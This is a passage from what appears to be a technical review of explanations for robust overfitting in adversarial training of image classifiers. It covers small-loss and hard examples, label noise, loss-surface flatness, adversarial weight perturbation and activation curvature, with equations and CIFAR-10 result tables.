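2. If ℓᵢ is at least the threshold ℓ_min, leave it unchanged.
3. If ℓᵢ is below ℓ_min, replace it with an adjusted loss.
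4. Average the losses over the batch and update the weights.

There are two versions of the third step. Loss scaling multiplies the loss by ℓ_min/ℓᵢ, so that an image with a loss of 0.15 counts ten times as much as before. The multiplier has to stay fixed while the computer works out the gradient, because otherwise the adjusted loss would always equal ℓ_min and its gradient would be zero. The other version, weight perturbation, temporarily moves the weights *w* in the direction that most increases the total loss of the small-loss images:

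$$g = \nabla_w \sum_{i:\,\ell_i \le \ell_{\min}} \ell_i, \qquad v = \gamma \, \frac{\|w\|}{\|g\|} \, g$$

It then computes the loss of those images at *w* + *v*. The constant γ sets the size of the move. The table gives results for the PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Method | PGD-20, best → final | AutoAttack, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.29% → 44.43% | 47.99% → 42.08% |
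| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90% → 56.87% | 28.12% → 26.93% |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48% → 57.65% | 50.70% → 50.32% |

Loss scaling seems to eliminate robust overfitting under PGD-20, but under AutoAttack the same network is far less robust than one trained with plain adversarial training. Yu, Han and colleagues expected this weakness and say they designed loss scaling only to verify the cause of robust overfitting. The result is poor evidence for that cause, because a network that never became very robust has less robustness to lose.

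The success of weight perturbation doesn't show that small-loss images cause robust overfitting. *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared MLCAT, which perturbs the weights using small-loss images, with adversarial weight perturbation, an older method that uses all the images to flatten the loss surface. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.12% to 49.85% with the older method and from 50.54% to 50.46% with MLCAT. Most of the benefit therefore comes from perturbing the weights at all, and choosing the small-loss images adds about half a point.

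### Hard examples and data quality

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, blame nearly the opposite group, the images that networks find hardest to learn. They scored each training image by the share of epochs in which the network classified it correctly under attack:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{t : f_t(x+\delta) = y\}\big|$$

Here *T* is the number of epochs and *f*ₜ is the network at epoch *t*. An image that the network gets right in 150 of 200 epochs scores 0.75. The scores vary a lot between training runs, but the ranking of the images is consistent across random starts, training methods and architectures, so the final ranking combines those from several runs. The lowest-ranked images tend to look ambiguous or to fit their labels badly, although few are mislabelled.

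They then split the CIFAR-10 training set into high-quality and low-quality halves with balanced classes. Training on the high-quality half produced almost no robust overfitting. In a finer test, the decline vanished after they removed the lowest-quality images, about 30% of the set for ordinary adversarial training or 50% for TRADES. Removing the same number of images at random usually left a clear decline, so the smaller training set wasn't the reason.

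The low-quality images also contribute little to peak robust accuracy. With early stopping, removing up to 40% of the CIFAR-10 images, starting with the lowest quality, lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one point. The same was true for up to 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of TinyImageNet. In ordinary training, however, the low-quality half gave higher clean accuracy than the high-quality half.

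This experiment identifies the harmful images well but doesn't explain why they are harmful. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* proposes that they depend on features the network cannot represent. Its evidence comes from 60 networks of each architecture, trained in six ways with ten random seeds each. At peak robust accuracy, all 60 ResNet-18 networks failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. The number was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for the larger WRN-34-10, so many of these "robustly unlearnable" images are hard only for smaller networks.

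In another experiment, ResNet-18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 subsets in which unlearnable images replaced 0% to 20% of the learnable ones. The decline worsened as the share of unlearnable images rose. This is stronger evidence than removal alone, because the training set stayed the same size.

However, the number of unlearnable images can't be the only factor. WRN-34-10 has less than a third as many as the smaller ResNet-18, but in Yu, Han and colleagues' runs its robust accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 8.2 points, compared with 7.9 for ResNet-18.

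The hard-example and easy-example findings may partly describe the same images. An image that is hard before the learning-rate drop and memorised afterwards would count as low-quality in one study and as newly small-loss in the other. But if this were the full explanation, removing large-loss images at epoch 100 should have prevented the decline, and it didn't. A simple check would be to see which images appear in both groups.

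### Memorised one-hot labels

A one-hot label gives the labelled class a probability of 1 and every other class a probability of 0. Dong, Xu and colleagues argue in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) that robust overfitting happens when a network memorises such labels for attacked images that don't warrant so much confidence.

They first tested whether a network can memorise attacked images, by training a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. No general rule could fit these labels, so the network had to learn each image individually. TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, but ordinary adversarial training failed to converge.

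The two losses behave so differently because TRADES includes a loss on unaltered images. In the first 25 epochs, the network began to learn the random labels of the clean images, and only later those of the attacked ones. Ordinary adversarial training has no such easy start, and its gradients are unstable. If *J* is the loss under attack and θ₁ and θ₂ are two sets of weights, then

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1) - \nabla J(\theta_2)\| \le \|\nabla \ell(\theta_1) - \nabla \ell(\theta_2)\| + 2\varepsilon K$$

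where *K* limits how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. Even if the two sets of weights are almost identical, the attack may choose different perturbations for them, and the gradient can then jump by up to 2ε*K*. When Dong, Xu and colleagues started with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the loss under attack, ordinary adversarial training could memorise the random labels too. The network therefore had enough capacity all along.

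This shows that memorisation is possible, but not that it causes the decline on real labels. As evidence that it does, Dong, Xu and colleagues point out that robust overfitting does not occur at small perturbation radii, where one-hot labels are more appropriate. They also found that two independently trained networks largely agree on which images are hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between their losses (1 would mean identical rankings). Both observations are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it.

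Their remedy is temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average **p**ᵢ of the network's predictions for each training image. After each epoch,

$$\mathbf{p}_i \leftarrow 0.9\,\mathbf{p}_i + 0.1\,f_\theta(x_i)$$

The training loss then includes a penalty, $w\,\|f_\theta(x_i') - \hat{\mathbf{p}}_i\|^2$, where $x_i'$ is the attacked image and $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_i$ is the average rescaled to sum to 1. The weight *w* rises gradually to 30. If the network's predictions for an image had low confidence early in training, the penalty discourages very high confidence later. The table compares this method with other remedies on a ResNet-18, using AutoAttack at 8/255.

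| Method | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 | 84.82% |
| Label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 | 85.16% |
| Co-teaching | 49.60% | 48.49% | 1.11 | 82.22% |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21% | 49.73% | 0.48 | 81.86% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 50.42% | 49.83% | 0.59 | 85.26% |
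| Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 | 82.79% |

Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount and removes about a fifth of the fall in robust accuracy. Temporal ensembling adapts to each image and removes more than four fifths. This suggests that the labels of particular images cause most of the fall. However, temporal ensembling's penalty also limits late changes to the network's predictions in general, so it might reduce the fall even if labels weren't the cause.

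Co-teaching is relevant to the dispute about easy and hard examples. It trains two networks together, and each selects the other's training images by filtering out those with suspect labels, normally the ones with large losses. Co-teaching prevented most of the fall in robust accuracy, whereas Yu, Han and colleagues still saw a decline after removing large-loss images. Timing may explain the difference, since they did not start removing images until epoch 100.

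### Label noise created by the attack

Some datasets contain wrong labels, and fitting them makes a network easier to attack. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) showed this by adding random labels to training sets. As the share of random labels increased, the error under attack rose sharply, while the error on clean test images rose much more slowly.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training in effect introduces wrong labels even if every original label is right. For example, an attack might make a group of cat images so ambiguous that the right label would be 90% cat and 10% other animals, while the training label is still 100% cat. In their analysis, this is equivalent to giving at least 10% of those images a wrong label.

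They prove a lower limit on this noise, $p_e$, for attacks that use the true label probabilities. With probability at least 1 − κ,

$$p_e \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M - \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\kappa)}{2N}}$$

Here *q* is the average true probability of the given labels and *N* is the number of images. *L* limits how quickly the true probability changes with the image, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability. At small radii, the first term makes the guaranteed noise grow with the radius and the ambiguity of the images. But the lower bound may be negative, and then it guarantees nothing. This always happens if every image has one certain label, because *q* is then 1 and the first term is zero.

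Two control experiments give better support. Dong, Liu and Shang used an already robust network to attack 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a new network on this fixed set with ordinary training. The new network clearly overfitted at large radii such as 16/255. When they used random Gaussian noise instead of the attack, it didn't overfit even at 80/255. So distorting the images is not enough to cause overfitting, and overfitting can occur even when the attack doesn't keep adapting to the network.

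The label-noise explanation also led them to look for double descent over time, which ordinary networks show when many training labels are wrong. They trained a WRN-28-5 at a fixed learning rate for far longer than usual. Its robust test error rose as expected but began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. Rice and colleagues had treated robust overfitting and double descent as separate, and this result suggests that the earlier runs were too short to show the connection. The late fall in error is of little practical use, since early stopping reaches a good network in a fraction of the time.

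Dong, Liu and Shang propose replacing the one-hot label with an adversarially trained network's predictions, softened and mixed with the original label. Training one network on another's predictions is called distillation, and the network that supplies the predictions is the teacher. They regard distillation from a teacher of the same architecture as almost equivalent to their method. In the table above, distillation reduced the fall to 0.59 points, though that version also averaged the weights.

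A teacher's soft labels help only if they are soft for unlearnable images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* compares two robust teachers by their entropy on these images, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 2.30 for an even spread over ten classes. Across five distillation methods, students of the teacher with an entropy of 0.059 lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy after their peak, while students of the teacher with an entropy of 1.882 lost 0.53. Among a larger group of published models, the more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students.

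The same work explains this with a simplified two-layer network that can detect one robust feature but not another. The network learns the detectable feature first, and then the learnable images barely affect its weights. The unlearnable images still produce large gradients, so the network fits their random background noise, which an attacker can exploit. The proof shows that robust test error approaches zero without unlearnable images but is at least about one half with a small share of them. Labels from a teacher with low confidence on those images prevent this, while a confident teacher's labels have almost the same effect as one-hot labels. Because the proof assumes that the network cannot detect the second feature, it shows only that the mechanism is possible. The evidence that real networks work this way comes from the CIFAR-10 experiments.

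### Features that don't carry over to new images

Yu, Shi and colleagues describe robust overfitting in terms of the features a network learns. They call a feature robust if it stays correlated with the label under attack, and "non-effective" if it is robust on the training images but not on the test images. As the network fits the training images more closely than the test images, more features become non-effective, until they dominate further learning.

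To find where these features come from, Yu, Shi and colleagues tested two changes to the small-loss training images at epoch 100. Removing the images greatly reduced the decline in robust test accuracy. When they kept the images but stopped attacking them, the decline was still severe. They concluded that the images themselves, not the perturbations, cause robust overfitting.

This conclusion is too strong. Training on unattacked images does not train the network to stay robust on them, so robustness could fall for that reason alone. The paper's results suggest this, since setting the radius for small-loss images to zero gave a final robust accuracy of 36.61%, below the 42.01% of plain adversarial training.

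They also attacked the small-loss images at larger radii, up to 24/255, while keeping the test radius at 8/255. The table shows AutoAttack results on a PreAct ResNet-18.

| Radius for small-loss images | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.17% | 36.61% | 8.6 | 86.71% |
| 8/255 | 47.74% | 41.42% | 6.3 | 83.87% |
| 12/255 | 48.59% | 45.36% | 3.2 | 80.85% |
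| 16/255 | 49.11% | 46.24% | 2.9 | 76.84% |
| 24/255 | 46.86% | 44.63% | 2.2 | 72.71% |

Stronger attacks reduced the decline but never eliminated it, and at 16/255 they lowered clean accuracy by 7 points. Augmenting the small-loss images also reduced the decline.

Non-effective features can explain why two opposite treatments both work. One earlier method gives small-loss images less weight, which reduces the influence of their non-effective features. MLCAT raises the loss on these images, which stops the network from fitting them so closely. But an explanation that fits both treatments is hard to test. Non-effective features are described as "robust in training but not on new images", which is close to a definition of robust overfitting. Yu, Shi and colleagues also measure these features only indirectly, through the loss.

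Cross-class features are features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car, which training with one-hot labels penalises. Wei and colleagues propose that the network learns shared features early in training and later stops using them because that is the only way left to lower the training loss.

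The last layer of a network computes each class score by multiplying every feature $g_j(x)$ by a weight $W_{ij}$ and adding up the results. Wei and colleagues collected these products into a vector for each class, averaged over attacked test images of that class. They then measured the cosine similarity $C_{ij}$ between the vectors of every two classes and added up the positive values:

$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i \ne j} \max(C_{ij}, 0)$$

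A high class attribution similarity (CAS) means the network relies heavily on shared features. At a radius of 8/255, CAS was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the end. At 2/255, it hardly changed between the best and final checkpoints. At 16/255, it peaked at only 17.5 and fell to 8.4, so the network had fewer shared features to lose. CAS also fell between the best and final checkpoints on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, under the ℓ2 norm and in a vision transformer. With distillation, it did not fall much.

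A model with three classes shows why a larger radius would make a network abandon shared features. Each class has one feature of its own, with weight $w_1$, and shares one with each other class, with weight $w_2$. All features that are present have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The loss is the score of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. Under attack, its average is

$$-w_1(\mu - 2\varepsilon) - w_2\left(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} - 2\varepsilon\right)$$

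plus a small penalty on large weights. The extra term σ/√π appears because the strongest wrong class is the one against which the shared feature helps least. Training therefore sets $w_2$ to zero once ε exceeds ½(μ − σ/√π), while $w_1$ stays positive until ε reaches ½μ. Wei and colleagues prove that raising $w_2$ from zero up to $w_1$ would still make correct answers under attack more likely. Softer labels raise the radius at which the network abandons the shared features.

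The model describes only the end of training, so the claim that networks first learn shared features and then drop them depends on the CAS measurements. CAS and robust accuracy fall together in those measurements, but this doesn't establish that one causes the other. CAS also fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, a failure with a different mechanism, so a low value may be a symptom of lost robustness rather than its cause.

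### What theory says about robust generalisation

*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) shows that memorising the training data can require a much smaller network than real robustness. The paper adds a lookup rule to a non-robust classifier: if an image is within ε of a training image, return that image's label. The combined classifier is correct on new clean images and on attacked training images but fails on attacked new images, much like an overfitted network.

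With *N* training images of *D* values each, the lookup rule needs roughly *N* × *D* extra parameters. For the hardest datasets, the number of parameters a classifier needs to be robust on new images grows exponentially with *D*. Photographs may require far fewer. On CIFAR-10, *N* × *D* is 154 million, over four times the number of parameters in WRN-28-10, but Dong, Xu and colleagues' WRN-28-10 still fitted almost all the attacked training images. Real networks can therefore memorise with fewer parameters than this construction uses. Li and Li also prove that adversarial training of a two-layer network on simplified data ends in memorisation.

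Another approach is to study how much a trained network would change if one training image were different. *PRBench* (2025) reviews this work and highlights a result based on approximate smoothness, which allows the gradient to jump by a fixed amount between nearly identical weights. Dong, Xu and colleagues' 2ε*K* is such a jump, and it adds a term to the upper limit on the gap between training and test performance. This is consistent with test performance declining more at larger perturbation radii, but an upper limit can't show that a gap must appear.

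More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a lower limit on the gap instead. For a squared loss,

$$\text{robust test loss} - \text{robust training loss} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{\hat R_0} + L\varepsilon\right)^2$$

where σ² is now the unavoidable noise in the labels, $\hat R_0$ is the loss on clean training images and *L* limits how quickly the network's output changes with the image. A network that fits noisy labels too closely must therefore do worse on new images. But this is also true without an attack, and the guaranteed gap shrinks as the radius grows. The result therefore doesn't explain why robust accuracy declines when clean accuracy doesn't, or why the decline is worse at 8/255 than at 2/255.

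### Which explanations fit together

Most of the explanations based on hard images and labels are compatible. A network may be unable to learn some images robustly, the attack may make their labels less appropriate, and one-hot training may then force the network to memorise them. The network could also abandon shared features as part of the same process. Softer labels should help under each explanation, so their success supports the whole group without showing which one is right.

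The claim that the attack creates label noise is more doubtful. Li and Li assume that images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, and cite evidence that this holds for real image datasets. If so, no allowed change can turn an image into a real example of another class, and their lookup rule overfits without any wrong labels. The attack could still make an image more ambiguous, but nobody can measure the "true" label probabilities directly. Human labels for attacked images, especially low-quality ones, would be the most useful evidence.

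The explanations also differ on three experiments:

- **Removing hard images.** This should prevent the decline if memorised labels or unlearnable images cause it, but not if small-loss images do. The data-quality and co-teaching results favour the first view, and the removal at epoch 100 favours the second.
- **Training for thousands of epochs.** Label noise predicts the eventual recovery that Dong, Liu and Shang observed. The feature-based explanations give no reason for the network to recover features it has abandoned.
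- **Training at radii above 8/255.** More label noise should make the decline worse, unless the network can no longer fit the training images. Both feature-based explanations predict a milder decline, which the table of radii supports only weakly.

The evidence is strongest for hard images, because researchers have both removed and added them, and the decline in robust accuracy changed as expected. It is weaker for small-loss images, since the remedy that works doesn't depend much on selecting them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead attributes robust overfitting to the training objective, but Dong, Liu and Shang's network overfitted on a fixed set of attacked images, without a min-max objective.

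## Causes found in the loss surface and the training objective

Robust overfitting may also depend on the final weights and on how much the loss rises when those weights change slightly. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* names sharp loss surfaces and memorisation as key factors.

A loss surface shows how the loss depends on the weights. If a network had only two weights, each pair of values would be a point on a map, and the average loss would be the height of the ground. Training moves the weights downhill. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move a little in any direction, and sharp if it rises quickly. Training and test images give slightly different surfaces, so the lowest point for the training images is a little off the lowest point for the test images. This mismatch raises the test loss only slightly if the minimum is flat, but can raise it a lot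 if the minimum is sharp.

In adversarial training, the height of the loss surface is the loss after PGD has attacked every image. The strongest attack depends on the weights, so each point on the surface needs a new attack. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, point out that earlier studies reused images attacked at the original weights, which underestimates the loss at other weights. Those studies found no clear link between flatness and robustness.

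Wu and colleagues found a link between the sharpness of the loss surface and robust overfitting. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and plotted the loss along random directions in weight space, generating new attacks at each point. The surface stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then became sharper as the network overfitted. By the end, robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images. They saw the same pattern on SVHN and CIFAR-100, with two other architectures, under the ℓ2 norm and with two smoother learning-rate schedules.

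### How closely flatness goes with robustness

Flatness is hard to compare across networks by eye. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, therefore measured how much a change ν to the weights *w* raises the loss under attack:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell(f_{w+\nu}(x+\delta), y)\Big] - \max_{\delta \in S} \ell(f_w(x+\delta), y)$$

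This average-case measure uses ten random changes to the weights, with the change in each layer limited to half the length of that layer's weights. The worst-case measure takes the maximum instead of the average, using gradient ascent to search for the change that raises the loss most. It limits changes to 0.3% of each layer's length because the loss rises much faster in a direction chosen to increase it than in a random one. The table below calls both measures sharpness because low values mean a flat surface.

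Stutz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in many ways and compared each network's sharpness with its loss on attacked test images. The correlation was 0.85 for average-case sharpness and 0.54 for worst-case sharpness. It was only 0.27 when they measured average-case sharpness on unattacked images, so an ordinary flatness test is a poor predictor of robustness.

The table shows some of their results. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack at 8/255, on 1,000 test images.

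| Training method | Early-stopped robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 46.4% | 45.7% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Random label noise | 44.5% | 43.8% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| TRADES | 46.6% | 43.3% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD | 43.1% | 41.4% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
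| SiLU activation | 46.3% | 40.0% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Label smoothing | 46.0% | 38.8% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Plain adversarial training | 45.4% | 37.2% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Flatter networks tend to lose less robustness after their peak, but their peaks are not consistently higher. Stutz and colleagues sorted the methods they tested into three groups by final robust accuracy. The best group had an average sharpness of 0.40 and lost 0.7 points after the peak, while the worst had an average sharpness of 1.21 and lost 6.6 points. With early stopping, the two groups were almost equal, at 46.4% and 45.6%. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat minima, gave the flattest network in their table but a lower peak than plain training.

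Confidence probably accounts for part of the 0.85 correlation. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases does not change a network's decisions, but it makes wrong answers more confident, which raises both the loss and its sensitivity to weight changes. Label smoothing, which discourages confidence, nearly halved average-case sharpness but raised final robust accuracy by only 1.6 points. Stutz and colleagues found that lowering a very high loss under attack often makes the network less confident in its mistakes without correcting them.

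### What happens when the weights are rescaled

Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that some flatness measures can be given almost any value without changing the network's predictions. In a network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output the same. But a fixed change to the weights is then smaller relative to the first layer's weights and larger relative to the next layer's.

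Stutz and colleagues tested how weight scale affects measures of sharpness by halving and doubling the weights of every convolutional layer. Batch normalisation follows each of these layers and cancels the change in scale, so robustness did not change. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a common measure of sharpness that gives the loss's greatest curvature in any direction, still rose from 1,990 to 7,936 when they halved the weights and fell to 505 when they doubled them. Their own measures limit the change in each layer's weights in proportion to the size of those weights, so they hardly moved. Average-case sharpness stayed between 1.21 and 1.36, and worst-case sharpness between 6.48 and 6.50.

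Other changes can still distort a flatness measure. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights per class. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the class scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this shift can make one popular estimate of flatness arbitrarily large, and that subtracting the average row from every row before measuring flatness prevents this.

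The shift should also affect Stutz and colleagues' measures, since it increases the norm of the last layer's weights and so allows larger changes to them. The effect is probably small in practice. The cross-entropy gradients for the rows add up to zero, so training doesn't create such a shift, and weight decay shrinks any present at the start.

A flat minimum doesn't guarantee robustness on individual images either. Opazo examines a robustness certificate that assumes the loss has no slope at a minimum. This is true of the average loss but not of the loss on each image. In the counterexample, three training points lie at *x* = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of two thirds, and the slopes of the loss on the three points cancel although none is zero. Moving *x* to 0.99 raises the loss on a point with label 1 by 0.00232, more than 210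 times the increase the certificate allows.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues proposed adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which makes the surface flatter by attacking the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_w \max_v \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\delta_i \in S} \ell(f_{w+v}(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)$$

The same weight change *v* applies to all the images, while each image has its own perturbation δᵢ. The procedure for each batch is as follows.

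1. Attack every image with PGD-10 at the current weights *w*.
2. Compute the gradient *g* of the batch's average loss with respect to the weights, and move each layer *l* in the direction that raises the loss, by $v_l = \gamma \|w_l\| \, g_l / \|g_l\|$.
3. Compute the gradient again at *w* + *v*, on the same attacked images.
4. Subtract *v* to restore the original weights.
5. Update *w* with the gradient from step 3.

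AWP updates the weights using the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, whereas ordinary training uses the gradient at *w*. The weights can therefore settle only where the loss around them is also low. The constant γ is usually 0.005, which moves each layer's weights by 0.5% of their norm. MLCAT's weight perturbation works the same way but uses only the images with small loss in step 2.

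AWP adds about 8% to the training time. This is close to the expected increase, since AWP adds one forward and backward pass per batch to the 11 that PGD-10 and the normal update already need. Taking 5 or 10 steps to find *v* gave almost the same robustness as taking one.

The table shows Wu and colleagues' results for a PreAct ResNet-18 under PGD-20, averaged over five runs with γ = 0.01.

| Dataset, norm | Plain, best → final | AWP, best → final | Final clean accuracy, plain / AWP |
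|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.36% → 44.49% | 59.12% → 55.87% | 89.85% / 92.59% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.87% → 65.03% | 72.57% → 67.73% | 93.25% / 95.22% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.79% → 44.44% | 55.39% → 54.73% | 84.56% / 81.11% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.15% → 65.93% | 72.69% → 72.08% | 88.96% / 89.71% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.22% → 20.82% | 30.71% → 30.28% | 54.61% / 54.39% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 41.33% → 35.27% | 45.60% → 44.66% | 60.50% / 64.40% |

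On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, AWP raised robust accuracy by 10.3 points at the end of training and by 2.6 points at the best checkpoint, so about three quarters of the final gain comes from avoiding the decline. The rest is still valuable because early stopping can't raise the peak. Clean accuracy at the end of training fell by 3.5 points, though it rose in most of the other settings.

AWP doesn't always prevent robust overfitting. On SVHN under ℓ2, the network with AWP lost 4.8 points after its peak, compared with 1.8 for plain training, although it still finished higher. Stutz and colleagues also saw AWP networks overfit when the weight perturbation was too small.

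The gains also hold under AutoAttack. With a WRN-34-10, AWP raised robust accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% for plain adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES. It also raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 84.65% to 85.36%. With extra unlabelled images and a WRN-28-10, robust accuracy rose only from 59.53% to 60.05%. Wu and colleagues chose these checkpoints by test accuracy, which slightly inflates all the figures.

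### Whether flatness causes robustness

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is the best evidence that a flatter loss surface improves robustness, because it targets flatness directly and robustness improves. But AWP also makes the training images harder to fit, and that alone could explain the improvement.

A flat loss surface isn't enough for high robust accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised γ to 0.02, the surface became flatter and the gap between training and test robust accuracy shrank, but robust accuracy fell on both the training and test images. Early stopping gave the flattest surface of the methods they compared but not the highest robust accuracy, because the network had reached only 60% robust accuracy on the training images.

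Random changes to the weights show even more clearly that two similarly flat networks can differ greatly in robustness. Wu and colleagues had to make these changes as large as the weights themselves to get a surface about as flat as AWP's with γ = 0.005. The resulting network was less robust than one trained without them, because it could no longer fit the training images well. Random noise can still help if training uses it differently. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) smooths the weight updates with an approximation to Gaussian noise and reports a flatter surface and higher clean and robust accuracy.

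*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that small adversarial changes to the weights raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, while large ones lowered it. Its explanation is that the network has to use some of its capacity to resist the weight changes. It attributes AWP's gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting, which agrees with the CIFAR-10 results above.

Flatness can also be a side effect of methods that don't perturb the weights. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) softens the training labels and reaches a flatter minimum than plain adversarial training. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, random label noise gave a lower worst-case sharpness (0.93) than AWP (2.68), which trains against harmful weight changes.

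Wu and colleagues' theoretical argument for AWP uses an upper bound on test error that includes the average rise in training error under random weight changes. The bound applies to a network with random noise added to its weights, not the noise-free network used in practice. It also doesn't imply that a sharp minimum must generalise badly.

The most likely explanation is that networks that fit their attacked training images too closely end up in sharp minima, and that methods that hinder this fit leave the loss surface flatter. This is compatible with the explanations based on memorised labels. Weight averaging, another method for reaching flatter minima, is less consistent with it, because on its own it left Stutz and colleagues' network about as sharp as plain training did.

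### Low-curvature activation functions

An activation function transforms the output of each unit in a network. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, while smoother functions bend gradually. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) propose that activations with high curvature, which they define as the largest value of the function's second derivative, make robust overfitting worse.

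Their argument concerns how the output changes with the image, not with the weights. For a two-layer network $f(x) = w_2^\top \sigma(w_1 x)$, the second derivatives with respect to the image are

$$\nabla_x^2 f = w_1^\top \, \mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(w_1 x) \odot w_2\big) \, w_1$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A smaller σ″ tends to make the output closer to a straight line around the image. If everything else stays the same, an attacker then needs a larger change to reach the decision boundary. The other factors do change during training, though, so Singla and colleagues present this as an intuition and not a proof.

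They trained ResNet-18 networks with five activation functions, ranging in curvature from LiSHT (highest) to SiLU (lowest). SiLU is *x* multiplied by the sigmoid of *x*. ReLU has no second derivative at its corner and serves as the baseline. They attacked the networks with PGD-20 at 8/255 and used a validation set to choose the best checkpoint.

| Activation | CIFAR-10, final robust training accuracy | CIFAR-10, best → final | CIFAR-100, best → final |
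|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.27% | 50.31% → 47.21% | 22.48% → 18.62% |
| ReLU | 82.46% | 51.06% → 49.25% | 25.91% → 18.81% |
| GeLU | 65.45% | 50.15% → 49.31% | 26.33% → 21.56% |
| Mish | 57.00% | 49.62% → 49.18% | 25.88% → 24.27% |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 49.41% → 48.91% | 25.82% → 24.29% |

On CIFAR-10, SiLU almost removed the decline, but only because its peak was lower. It finished slightly below ReLU in robust accuracy and 3.2 points below in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, SiLU finished 5.5 points above ReLU in robust accuracy and 1.1 points above in clean accuracy, but it was no better than ReLU with early stopping.

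Singla and colleagues then varied curvature within one family of functions, *x* multiplied by the sigmoid of β*x*, whose maximum curvature is β/2. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 increased the gap between training and test robustness from 1.8 to 38.6 points, but it also raised final robust test accuracy from its lowest value, 45.24%, to 50.63%. Low curvature reduced the gap by lowering training accuracy.

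The effect doesn't depend on smoothness. Leaky ReLU still has a corner, but a gentler one, because it multiplies negative inputs by a slope *k* instead of setting them to zero. With *k* = 0.5, the gap was 4.0 points, compared with 33.0 for ordinary ReLU, and final robust accuracy was slightly lower.

Stutz and colleagues' results contradict the claim that SiLU prevents robust overfitting. Their SiLU network reached about 94% robust accuracy on the training images, and its robust test accuracy fell 6.3 points from its peak, not much less than the 8.2 points for ReLU. Its loss surface was also sharper than the ReLU network's in the average case. The two groups used different learning rates, weight decay and numbers of attack steps, any of which could explain why one SiLU network fitted the attacked images and the other didn't. Wide networks may also benefit less from SiLU, since Singla and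 colleagues found that wide ReLU networks finished with about the same robust error as the best SiLU networks of the same width.

### The zero-sum objective and BETA

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. The usual min-max formula is a zero-sum game because the attacker raises the same loss that the trainer lowers. Both are meant to target classification error, but it jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient, so they use cross-entropy as a surrogate.

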